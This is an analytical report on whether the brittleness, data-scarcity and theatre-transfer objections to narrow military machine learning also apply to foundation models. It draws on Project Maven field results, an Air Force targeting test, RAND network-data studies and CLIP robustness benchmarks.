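# Brittleness and data hunger in military AI: do the objections to narrow machine learning hold for foundation models?

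## What the three objections claim and the terms needed to test them

Armed forces use machine learning to process more sensor data than people have time to review. In automatic target recognition, a model marks the vehicles, launchers or ships in drone video, satellite photographs or radar images. Other models translate intercepted speech, forecast when equipment will need maintenance or draft briefings. Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. They collect the examples, people attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its outputs match the labels.

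Early military machine-learning systems were narrow models, each trained on labelled examples of a single task. The best known is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017 to identify targets in surveillance data. Sceptics based three objections on these systems: the models fail when conditions differ from their training data, they need labelled combat data that barely exist, and what they learn in one theatre of war does not transfer to another.

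The technology has since changed. A foundation model learns from a large, broad body of data before its users apply it to a particular task. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, dates the change to 2017, when Google published the transformer, the network design behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The paper lists war-gaming, maintenance forecasting and logistics among the technology's military uses.

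There is good reason not to assume that objections drawn from narrow models apply to foundation models. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines military systems by type, from decision support to swarms to office work, and concludes that a criticism of one type will not always transfer to another. The failure of a vehicle detector from 2017 therefore proves little about a foundation model in 2026. Evidence of strengths is limited in the same way, since a foundation model may answer questions well and still be unable to find a tank under a tree.

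### The objections as claims that evidence could refute

The brittleness objection is the oldest of the three. Defence reporters have picked up a definition from *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), in which Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy aviator, wrote that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". The paper's examples are civilian: snow that half covers a lane marking, a branch across a road sign, and four stickers that cause software to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that performance often declines rapidly, and that variations a person would expect to be irrelevant can cause the decline.

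Taken literally, Cummings's definition fits every algorithm, since all of them rest on assumptions that some situation will break. The testable claim is that accuracy falls steeply when conditions move outside those covered in training. To check it, a tester must measure the same model's accuracy in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If a detector scores 90% in familiar conditions, a score of 85% in unfamiliar ones refutes the claim for that change of conditions, while a score of 40% supports it. For scores in between, the verdict depends on how the model is used, because accuracy that is good enough for drawing an analyst's attention to a field may be far too low for guiding a munition there.

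The data objection holds that a model needs many labelled combat examples to reach acceptable accuracy. Cummings estimates that recognising a stop sign takes tens of thousands of images. *Deep learning electromagnetic inversion with convolutional neural networks* (2018), a geophysics paper, repeats a lower rule of thumb from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, about 5,000 labelled examples per category. Militaries cannot collect either number for most enemy equipment. Defense One's *Don’t Neglect ‘Small-Data’ AI* (2023) quotes a 2017 warning by the analyst Elsa Kania that operational data can be hard to obtain, and that even a full dataset on one's own forces is a challenge. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report on an Air Force targeting test, contrasts this with self-driving cars, since anyone can film pedestrians and streetlights from every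 angle, but such images of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to collect.

So the objection has two halves, and people who argue about it often defend the wrong one. That labelled combat data are scarce is hardly in dispute. That a model needs them in bulk is the half that evidence could overturn, and a model that recognised military vehicles well after a few dozen labels, or none, would overturn it. (The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have carried the worry about data over to command decisions, where precedents are few.)

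The theatre objection is that a model trained for one theatre fails in another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues illustrate it with two scenarios but report no measurements. In the first, a targeting model trained in forest misidentifies vehicles in the desert. In the second, engineers train a system on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe, and repeatedly tune it to raise its European score. The system may then do badly in East Asia, even though its training data covered such terrain. The mechanism in the second scenario matters here because a foundation model also begins with broad training and then often goes through a narrow round of adjustment.

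This objection is formally a special case of brittleness, but it deserves its own test because a new theatre changes terrain, weather, vehicles and enemy habits together, and because the obvious remedy, labelling local data, is itself subject to the data objection. The strong version predicts that the model will fail on arrival, while the weak version predicts that it will need local retraining. If fifty labelled images and an afternoon were enough for that retraining, the weak version would describe only a logistical problem.

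Critics now raise these objections against foundation models too. In *The Case for Caution*, an essay for the defence publication War on the Rocks, Plummer (2025) argued that AI models remain brittle in ways that matter in combat: language models state falsehoods with confidence, and vision systems fail against simple camouflage. Plummer also argued that AI succeeded commercially in predictable settings rich in data, whereas battlefield data are "messy or absent". The essay combines the brittleness and data objections but does not raise the theatre objection. Its brief survey of failures may be enough to argue against reorganising the US military around AI, which is Plummer's purpose, but this report needs to distinguish between those failures. A language model that invents a fact and a detector that misses a camouflaged vehicle have failed in different ways, and a remedy for one may not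 fix the other.

Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, went further and called for a ban on generative AI in the control of any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false outputs). The AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, argues that generative models are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. This claim comes closest to a version of the brittleness objection that an experiment could settle.

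*Small Data's Big AI Potential* (Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early reply to the data objection. It argued that policymakers had wrongly come to equate AI with big data, and described five families of methods that need few labels. The two most relevant here are transfer learning and artificial data generation. Transfer learning trains a model where data are abundant and then adapts it to a task where they are scarce. The report's example is a bird-spotting app that starts from a general image classifier and needs only a handful of photographs of each rare species. Artificial data generation makes new training examples by cropping and rotating old ones or by rendering objects from computer-aided design models. The report also suggested that such methods could spare the Pentagon some of the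 labour of cleaning its "dirty data", the records that sit in separate, ageing systems.

This was a good answer to the claim that a model needs thousands of labels for every task. It did not address the other two objections, and was not meant to. For example, a bird classifier that learned from ten photographs per species may still fail on photographs taken in fog.

### A tank detector trained in summer

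Suppose an army trains a tank detector on drone video from one summer, then uses it in January. The training video shows green fields, dry roads and sharp shadows, and about half the clips contain a tank because the engineers chose them that way.

The summer detector example echoes a dubious story that lecturers have told for decades, about an army neural network that seemed to find tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, or morning from noon. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the widely used textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still presents the story as fact. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, finds that they contradict one another, and concludes that the event probably never happened. Models do pick up accidental cues of this sort, but the summer detector was invented to explain the problem and is not evidence of it.

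In statistical terms, the training video is a sample from a distribution p(x, y), where x is the image and y is its label, "tank" or "no tank". Distribution shift means that the distribution in use differs from the one in training. No method can guarantee a good classifier if the two may differ in any way, so researchers study restricted cases. They factor the joint distribution as either p(x) · p(y | x) or p(y) · p(x | y) and classify shifts by which factor has changed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual three categories.

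In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Snow, bare trees and flat light change how a scene looks, but a tank in that scene should still be labeled a tank. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brittleness objection is mostly about this kind of shift.

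There is a textbook repair. Engineers retrain the model and give each training image the weight

β(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

so that images typical of the new conditions count for more. If the summer video includes a few overcast days, this can help with a grey autumn. It cannot help with snow. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, the method requires that everything found in use had some chance of turning up in training. Where p_train(x) is zero the ratio is infinite, which is the formula's way of breaking down: there are no snowy images to give more weight to. Inputs of this sort, different in kind from the training data, are out-of-distribution. The snow has to come from somewhere else, and the hope behind pretraining is that it comes from the rest of the world's pictures.

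Label shift is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Half the training clips contained tanks, but over a real front the share might be one in a hundred. If the detector catches 95% of tanks and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty clips, 95% of its alarms on the balanced training set are genuine. In 10,000 clips from the front, 100 of which contain a tank, it finds 95 of the tanks and raises 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. Its accuracy, the share of clips it classifies correctly, is 95% in both cases.

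*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same insensitivity in foundation models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Skewing the class frequencies barely changed their accuracy. But accuracy can hold steady even when an analyst has to check five false alarms for every tank, which is a reason to distrust any military result reported only as accuracy on a balanced test set. Label shift is at least fairly easy to correct. Engineers can estimate how common tanks now are from the detector's known error rates and its average output on the new video, then adjust for the change without new labels, provided no new classes have appeared.

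Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so that p(y | x) changes. For example, both armies may drive the same Soviet-designed tank and some may change hands, or a new order may say that burnt-out hulks no longer count as enemy tanks. The image stays the same, but the right label changes. *When to Trust a PFN* also tested this case by shuffling the labels of the test data and leaving the inputs untouched. Accuracy collapsed, but a monitor that checked the inputs for shift stayed at its normal reading on all but one dataset, where the sampling had inadvertently altered the inputs slightly. The paper calls a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged "invisible in principle, however harmful".

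No amount of pretraining on images will fix that, because the images do not contain the missing fact. A foundation model that takes written instructions may have a practical advantage, since someone can rewrite its instructions, whereas a narrow model would need a relabelled dataset, but in either case someone has to know that the meaning has changed.

Real deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too simple for common problems, and analyses a form that combines the two. A move between theatres will usually combine all three kinds. The ground looks different, the mix of vehicles is different, and the same type of vehicle may belong to a different side.

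### Pretraining, and what happens after it

A narrow detector starts from random weights and learns everything, including what an edge or a shadow is, from its labelled clips. Pretraining teaches a model such general features beforehand, from other data. In self-supervised pretraining, the model learns from tasks built from the data, so nobody has to label anything. The training program hides part of an image and the model fills it in, or hides the next word of a text and the model predicts it. For pictures with captions, the task can be to match each picture to its caption. After enough training, the model turns any image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. This works for snowy scenes as well as grassy ones if the data included both.

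The army can then make a tank detector from such a model in several ways, which differ mainly in how many labels they need.

Zero-shot use requires no labelled examples. An engineer gives a model pretrained on captioned pictures two descriptions, such as "a tank in a field" and "an empty field", and the model picks the one that matches the image more closely. Few-shot adaptation uses a handful of labelled examples per class, often only to fit a small classifier on top of the pretrained model, whose own weights stay unchanged.

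Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on data from the task at hand, and it can work with surprisingly little. CSET's *Small data is also crucial for machine learning* describes researchers in Bangalore who started from a classifier of everyday photographs and taught it to locate kidneys in ultrasound images with 45 training examples, about a hundredth of the old rule of thumb for a single category. Ultrasound images look very different from everyday photographs, so the result is encouraging for other unusual sensors. But it covers only one organ, and kidneys don't try to avoid detection, as military targets may. Fine-tuning can also erase earlier learning. If the army adjusts all the weights on summer video, it may erase some of what the model had learned about winter, much as tuning for Europe did in the scenario from Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

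Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a large model's weights sit in big tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000, so the army trains 1.6% as many numbers. The "rank" in the name is the 8, which limits how complicated the correction can be. Since W never changes, engineers can keep one base model and store a small correction for each sensor, season or theatre. That makes the weak version of the theatre objection easier to manage, but someone still has to supply the local examples, which are scarcer than computing power.

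### Which data a "data-hungry" model needs

The complaint that machine learning is data-hungry runs together three kinds of data, which differ a great deal in price.

The data objection is about labelled task data, which are examples that people have annotated for a specific task, such as drone clips in which an analyst has drawn a box round each tank. Producing these data takes skilled labour, they are often secret, and they may not exist for new enemy equipment.

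Unlabelled data from the same sensor are recordings that nobody has annotated, such as months of drone video. Armed forces tend to have plenty, though according to Chahal and colleagues much of it is in poor order. Self-supervised pretraining can use this data without labels. The data's weakness is a lack of variety. A military may have a vast store of overhead imagery but very little from any other angle, because nobody needed the other angles at the time.

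General web data are the pictures and text that anyone can collect. ImageNet, which set off much of the progress in computer vision after 2009, had a million pictures, 1,000 for each of 1,000 categories, and paid workers had checked every label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the largest image collections now contain billions of pictures, with whatever descriptions came attached. This difference matters for the CSET reply because transfer learning from ImageNet still depended on a million human labels that someone else had paid for. Self-supervised pretraining removes most of that labelling too.

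A foundation model therefore needs far more data than a narrow one if every image is counted, but it may need far less of the only kind that an army cannot easily get. How much web data helps should depend on the sensor. The web has many photographs of tanks, taken in museums, at parades and recently in Ukraine, mostly from the ground. It has much less thermal imagery and very little synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and looks nothing like a photograph. If web pretraining is what makes foundation models robust, tests should show the benefit shrinking as the sensor becomes less like an ordinary camera.

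Web data also make brittleness harder to test. Everyone knows that the summer detector's training set had no snow, but hardly anyone can say what was in the billions of images used to pretrain a larger model. A good score on snowy tanks may only mean that those images included snowy tanks. This need not matter to an army that wants to find tanks in January, but it does matter when the enemy fields something that was not on the web last year. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, today's very large models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data".

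Those who think the old objections are out of date offer three replies. One is few-shot adaptation, which answers the data objection directly and the theatre objection in its weak form. Supporting this reply would need a result like the kidney study's, but for military vehicles and with test images from a different place than the few labelled examples.

Another is synthetic data, which here means training images made by a simulator or a generative model. A simulator can add snow to summer fields or place a new missile launcher among trees. Chahal and colleagues cautioned that the usefulness of the results depends on whether the assumptions behind them are valid. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real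 car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. Cummings warned in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that relying exclusively on simulation for weapons AI could lead to catastrophic oversights. Synthetic data should be judged by how well a model trained on it performs on real images.

The last term is robustness gained with scale, the idea that models pretrained on enough varied data stop being brittle. Testing this idea requires separating a gain in robustness from a general gain in accuracy. Suppose that, across many ordinary detectors, those that score 90% in summer score about 60% in winter, and those that score 95% in summer score about 70% in winter. A large new model that scores 95% in summer and 70% in winter is a better detector, but it is as brittle as its summer accuracy predicts. If it instead scores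 85% in winter, it is 15 points above that prediction, a surplus researchers call effective robustness. An army choosing between two detectors for January should take the one with the higher winter score, but the claim that pretraining has dealt with brittleness depends on effective robustness.

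## How narrow military systems failed in the field

Most of the public evidence for the three objections comes from Project Maven. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where an occasional failure would not be disastrous, and officials chose drone video. Analysts were spending their days counting cars and people on screens and typing the counts into spreadsheets, and nobody looked at most of the footage. According to Allen (2017), people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It wanted so many because the models had to work across different altitudes, image resolutions, viewing angles and object densities.

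Maven's engineers expected brittleness from the start. They dealt with it by using large numbers of labels to cover more conditions, so that fewer would be unfamiliar to the system.

### The first deployment, December 2017

The first models had to mark people, vehicles and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The team had trained them on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% just over a week in. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said the new area differed from the training video and might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that some of the videos had lacked. The team revised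 the algorithm six times in about eight days, and analysts corrected its mistakes as they worked.

The models had learned from a huge archive of the same broad region, but they were still wrong about two times in five in new surroundings. Six updates then halved the error rate in little more than a week. Sceptics can fairly emphasise the initial failure, and supporters the quick repair. Together, these results come close to the weak version of the theatre objection, which is that a model needs local retraining before it is much use. They offer less support for the strong version, because Shanahan said the system still worked when it arrived.

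However, the published account has no score for the models on their own archived video, so the size of the drop is unknown. If they had scored 65% there, then 60% in the field was only a small drop, and the later gain was the ordinary improvement of immature software. Shanahan also did not say how many new labels the six updates used. A few hundred would weaken the data objection, while tens of thousands would mean that the team had repeated the original labelling effort in a hurry.

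Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published a much less flattering history of Maven in 2026, after hundreds of interviews. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, puts the 2017 deployment in Somalia, whereas the report from the time put it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

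In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explained some of the problems. The software judged each frame of video separately, so markers flickered as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything it could, which distracted the analysts, and it worked poorly with their older computer systems. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how the software displayed its results. Eventually the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Some of these problems had nothing to do with distribution shift, since a detector that judges frames separately would probably flicker on footage from Nevada as well as Somalia.

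A system can be right 80% of the time and still wrong in most of its detections if the first figure measures recall, the share of real objects it finds, and the second reflects precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose 100 vehicles cross the screen, and the software marks 80 of them along with 120 bushes and goats. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. An official could truthfully report the recall while an operator truthfully complained about the precision. This is only one way to reconcile the figures, because neither the 2017 report nor Kraus's review defines its measure, and the figures may also come from different weeks.

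Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the more favourable figure, 80%, but left out the 60% that came before it.

### Jungle, snow and tanks

Maven's later moves between theatres are better evidence for the theatre objection, because the reported drops are larger. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks, including those that had lost their turrets, and objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

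American forces responded much as they had in 2017, but on a larger scale. They collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and had the companies that supplied the algorithms retrain them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes staff calling Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to demand better algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover, but this took time, and Manson argues that such a delay is most harmful to an army in the opening days of a war.

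These collapses had several causes. Manson says the early models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. If a model's training data included few tanks, its failure to find them reflects insufficient training rather than brittleness. Snow is a better test of brittleness, because the object stays the same while its surroundings change.

Maven reportedly identifies tanks correctly closer to 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. York (2024) cites Bloomberg for these figures in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article about Maven in Ukraine. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the comparison was with analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and describes the task as identifying "objects" rather than tanks specifically. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate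 dropped elsewhere.

If York's version is right, this is the closest thing in Maven's record to a proper test of brittleness, because one named change in conditions halved one system's accuracy on one type of target. However, the soldiers' own score in snow is missing, and a tank under snow is harder for anyone to see. If the soldiers also fell from 84% to 42%, the drop came from the pictures rather than the model, and the reverse is true if they stayed at 80%.

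The comparison with people has another weakness. Maven's staff had long struggled to judge their algorithms because they had no baseline for human accuracy, and they argued that the two were doing different jobs anyway. Software could search far more ground than any analyst, and a person could then check what it found. This is a reasonable defence, provided that the false alarms do not take up all the time that the software saves. (It would be a mistake, incidentally, to connect the 60% of 2017 with the 60% of 2024 and conclude that Maven had made no progress. The sensors and the targets had both changed.)

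Some shifts in conditions did milder damage. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, Probasco (2024) recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, and the developers quickly improved it for different weather conditions. The corps ran 90-day cycles of development and testing, timed to coincide with military exercises, which gave soldiers a regular way to get such problems to the engineers. Probasco reports no accuracy figures. A detector that gets only somewhat worse is unlikely to make the news, so the public record probably overrepresents collapses.

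Maven also shows how difficult and expensive it is to label data. The project began with several years of old video that it could not use, because the footage was stored in cupboards and was incompatible with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services then labelled new images so inconsistently that the project had to replace them. Some became frustrated and wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, to varying degrees. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

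These cases support the part of the data objection that hardly anyone disputes, that good labelled military data are scarce and expensive. Collecting more data may also bring only limited gains. In 2023 the project began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms eventually recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt the tracking.

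### The Air Force test and its 90%

The other famous case is an Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in December 2021. The defence press soon picked up the story, including Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021), whose headline said that the targeting AI "Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate" when the actual rate was "More Like 25%".

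*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, so the two figures don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article gives no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions, only the statement that it performed well when everything was perfect.

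The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change made the program perform worse.

The number of missiles in each image could by itself explain the failure. If the program had learned to expect one missile per image, and each new image held four, it could have marked one correctly and stopped. It would then have found 25% of the missiles without having any trouble with the angle or the sensor. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Simpson's description does not rule it out. Engineers could fix that fault far more easily than a general inability to recognise missiles from above.

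The confidence figure is more worrying than the accuracy figure, and Simpson thought so too. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An analyst can still use a weak detector that is well calibrated, by ignoring its doubtful detections and checking the rest. When confidence stays at 90% while accuracy is 25%, the analyst can't filter detections this way and gets no warning that the model is handling unfamiliar data. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for target detection.

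The test illustrates brittleness very well, but it is a poor measurement of it because the results come from one officer's approximate recollection of one experimental program.

### A controlled check on network data

Maven's figures have much the same defect. The public got them from officials and reporters, without a definition of accuracy or the test images. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, and nobody can repeat the ScanEagle trial with a foundation model to see whether it would have done better on the first day.

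Computer security offers a cleaner check because its records are dated and researchers can share some of them. The US Air Force asked RAND, a research institute, to study what AI cannot do for warfighters. In one volume of the resulting series, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two standard tasks: detecting network intrusions and identifying malicious software.

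Their main tool is the segmentation test. An analyst divides a dataset into periods, trains a model on one of them and scores it on others. The change in score as the periods get further apart gives a data decay rate, which the analyst can use to estimate the system's shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. Unlike the Maven figures, the test includes a score in familiar conditions to compare with the score in unfamiliar ones.

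As an additional check, Steier and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of values directly. For a single feature of the data, such as the length of a connection, it computes

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of records with a value no greater than x, and the maximum runs over all values of x. If 30% of the old connections lasted a second or less and 70% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.4. A value near zero means that the two periods look alike on that feature. The test is cheap, and on input features it needs no labels. For the same reason it misses concept shift, such as traffic that looks the same as before but now comes from an attacker. A segmentation test can catch that, at the cost of requiring recent labels.

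Steier and colleagues found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both tasks, and concluded that it can significantly limit how well AI performs them. How easily an analyst can detect the shift depends on the dataset. They also found that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality, which connects the brittleness objection to the data objection. If only recent records are useful, an organisation with ten years of logs may have only a year or two of usable training data, which limits how good its model can become.

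*AnoShift* (2022), a public benchmark built from network traffic, uses a similar design. Its training data cover 2006 to 2010, its "near" test data 2011 to 2013, and its "far" test data 2014 and 2015. Several detection methods performed worse over time. Since the data come in yearly files, anyone can run a new model on the same split.

The two studies establish that the decline in performance also occurs under controlled conditions and in data other than imagery. Neither shows how quickly a tank detector's performance would decline. People who attack networks keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so data on their attacks probably becomes outdated faster than pictures of terrain.

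Another volume in the RAND series, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), deals with the shift from peace to war, for which no army can collect data in advance. Zhang and colleagues used historical maintenance records to predict which parts would fail on the A-10C attack aircraft, so that units could deploy with the right spares for 30 days. Their machine-learning model made better predictions than the Air Force's current method and was much more cost-effective, although updating the current method with data brought it quite close. They could not say whether a kit chosen from peacetime data would be adequate in wartime, when rare failures might become more common. They also warned that splitting the records by base and depot would leave too little data for an algorithm to learn from. They expected regular retraining to help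 the models adapt once a war was under way.

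## Whether larger pretraining gives robustness on general image benchmarks

Civilian image benchmarks allow repeatable tests, which Maven's record does not. These tests can show whether pretraining on more data makes models less brittle, and to some extent why, because researchers can retrain a model with chosen images removed. They cannot show whether a model will find a launcher under trees, because nobody designed the benchmarks for military use.

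Most of these tests build on ImageNet, whose standard test set comes from the same collection effort as its training set. Other researchers have since added test sets that keep many of the same categories but use different kinds of images or newly collected ones. ImageNetV2 repeats the collection procedure with new photographs. ObjectNet shows rotated objects against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified.

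### Accuracy beyond what a baseline predicts

The earlier comparison of summer and winter scores used an invented baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, measured a real one by scoring 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. For 78 ordinary models, which nobody had modified for robustness, accuracy on the standard test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. The team fitted the baseline, β, to these models, so that effective robustness is

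ρ = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

The baseline is a straight line once both accuracies have gone through the logit transformation, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits the line to average accuracy over the usual shifted test sets and gets

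logit(expected shifted accuracy) = 0.76 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

An ordinary classifier that scores 76.2% on ImageNet has a logit of 1.16. The formula converts this to −0.61, which corresponds to an accuracy of 35% on the shifted photographs.

This trend also holds beyond ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) credits Taori's team and Miller and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) with finding it across many datasets, network designs and training methods.

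Effective robustness can mislead on its own. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points above the baseline on a test made from neighbouring video frames, but this training lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy on those same frames by 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore look for higher accuracy under shift as well as a gain over the baseline.

A 2020 study found that most techniques for improving robustness did not help with shifts that occur naturally in photographs. Success on artificially altered images, including images with simulated fog and snow, was at best a weak predictor of success on natural shifts. Only training on more diverse data helped across several natural shifts, by a point or two. Larger training sets did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the baseline.

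### Two models with the same ImageNet score

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was the first model to rise far above the line. It learned to match 400 million pictures from the web to their captions. For zero-shot use on ImageNet, it compares each image with one caption per category, such as "a photo of a lemon".

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares the best version with ResNet-101, an ordinary network that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on naturally shifted images as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet, and Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list its scores elsewhere: 70.1% on ImageNetV2, 88.9% on ImageNet-R, 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, 70.0% on ObjectNet and 77.2% on ImageNet-A.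 The average is 73.3%, where the fitted line predicts about 35%. That makes CLIP's effective robustness about 38 points. (The figure is approximate, because it sets one paper's line against another paper's scores.)

ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage in this comparison because its photographs were chosen for having fooled a ResNet, which puts a closely related ResNet at a disadvantage. ObjectNet is a fairer test. It is also more useful here because it tests strange angles and backgrounds, which caused some of the problems with Maven and the Air Force's missile detector.

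The comparison is also uneven because the baseline models were trained on ImageNet, so the standard test matches their training data and the other tests don't. CLIP was not trained on the dataset behind any of the tests. Some of its surplus may therefore reflect the baselines' inflated scores on the standard test, and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* notes that the usual measure relies on a single standard test set. This problem affects only the surplus, not the finding that CLIP classified 70% of ObjectNet's awkward photographs correctly.

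Memorised test images explain little of CLIP's accuracy. OpenAI's researchers searched its training data for near-copies of the test images in 35 datasets, found a median overlap of 2.2%, and estimated that the copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test, fewer than a very simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. The researchers found almost no images resembling these digits among the 400 million in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP sidesteps brittleness rather than solving it, in the hope that with enough variety in the training data "all data will be effectively in-distribution". They called this a naive assumption.

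CLIP's success therefore has two possible explanations, with different consequences for a military user. The benefit of broad training should extend to things that were never on the web if the training improved CLIP's ability to generalise to the unfamiliar, but not if it only widened coverage, so that fewer things were unfamiliar.

### Taking images out of the training set

CLIP differed from earlier models in at least five ways: it had more training images, different training images, captions during training, captions at test time, and a different training objective. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these as possible causes of its robustness. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because Taori's and Miller's teams had found that training models on random fractions of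 a single dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both sets had roughly the same accuracy under shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. They also pretrained a network, without text, on about 15 million Flickr pictures on which a CLIP-style model does show extra robustness. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 11% of pictures whose title or description contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP-style model. Changing the training objective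 or the wording of the captions used at test time made little or no difference to robustness.

The robustness therefore came from the pictures the model was trained on. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use a huge and varied collection without paying anyone to label it. This is encouraging for armies with archives of unlabelled video, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle new kinds of images or had already seen similar ones in training, since a varied collection could help in either way.

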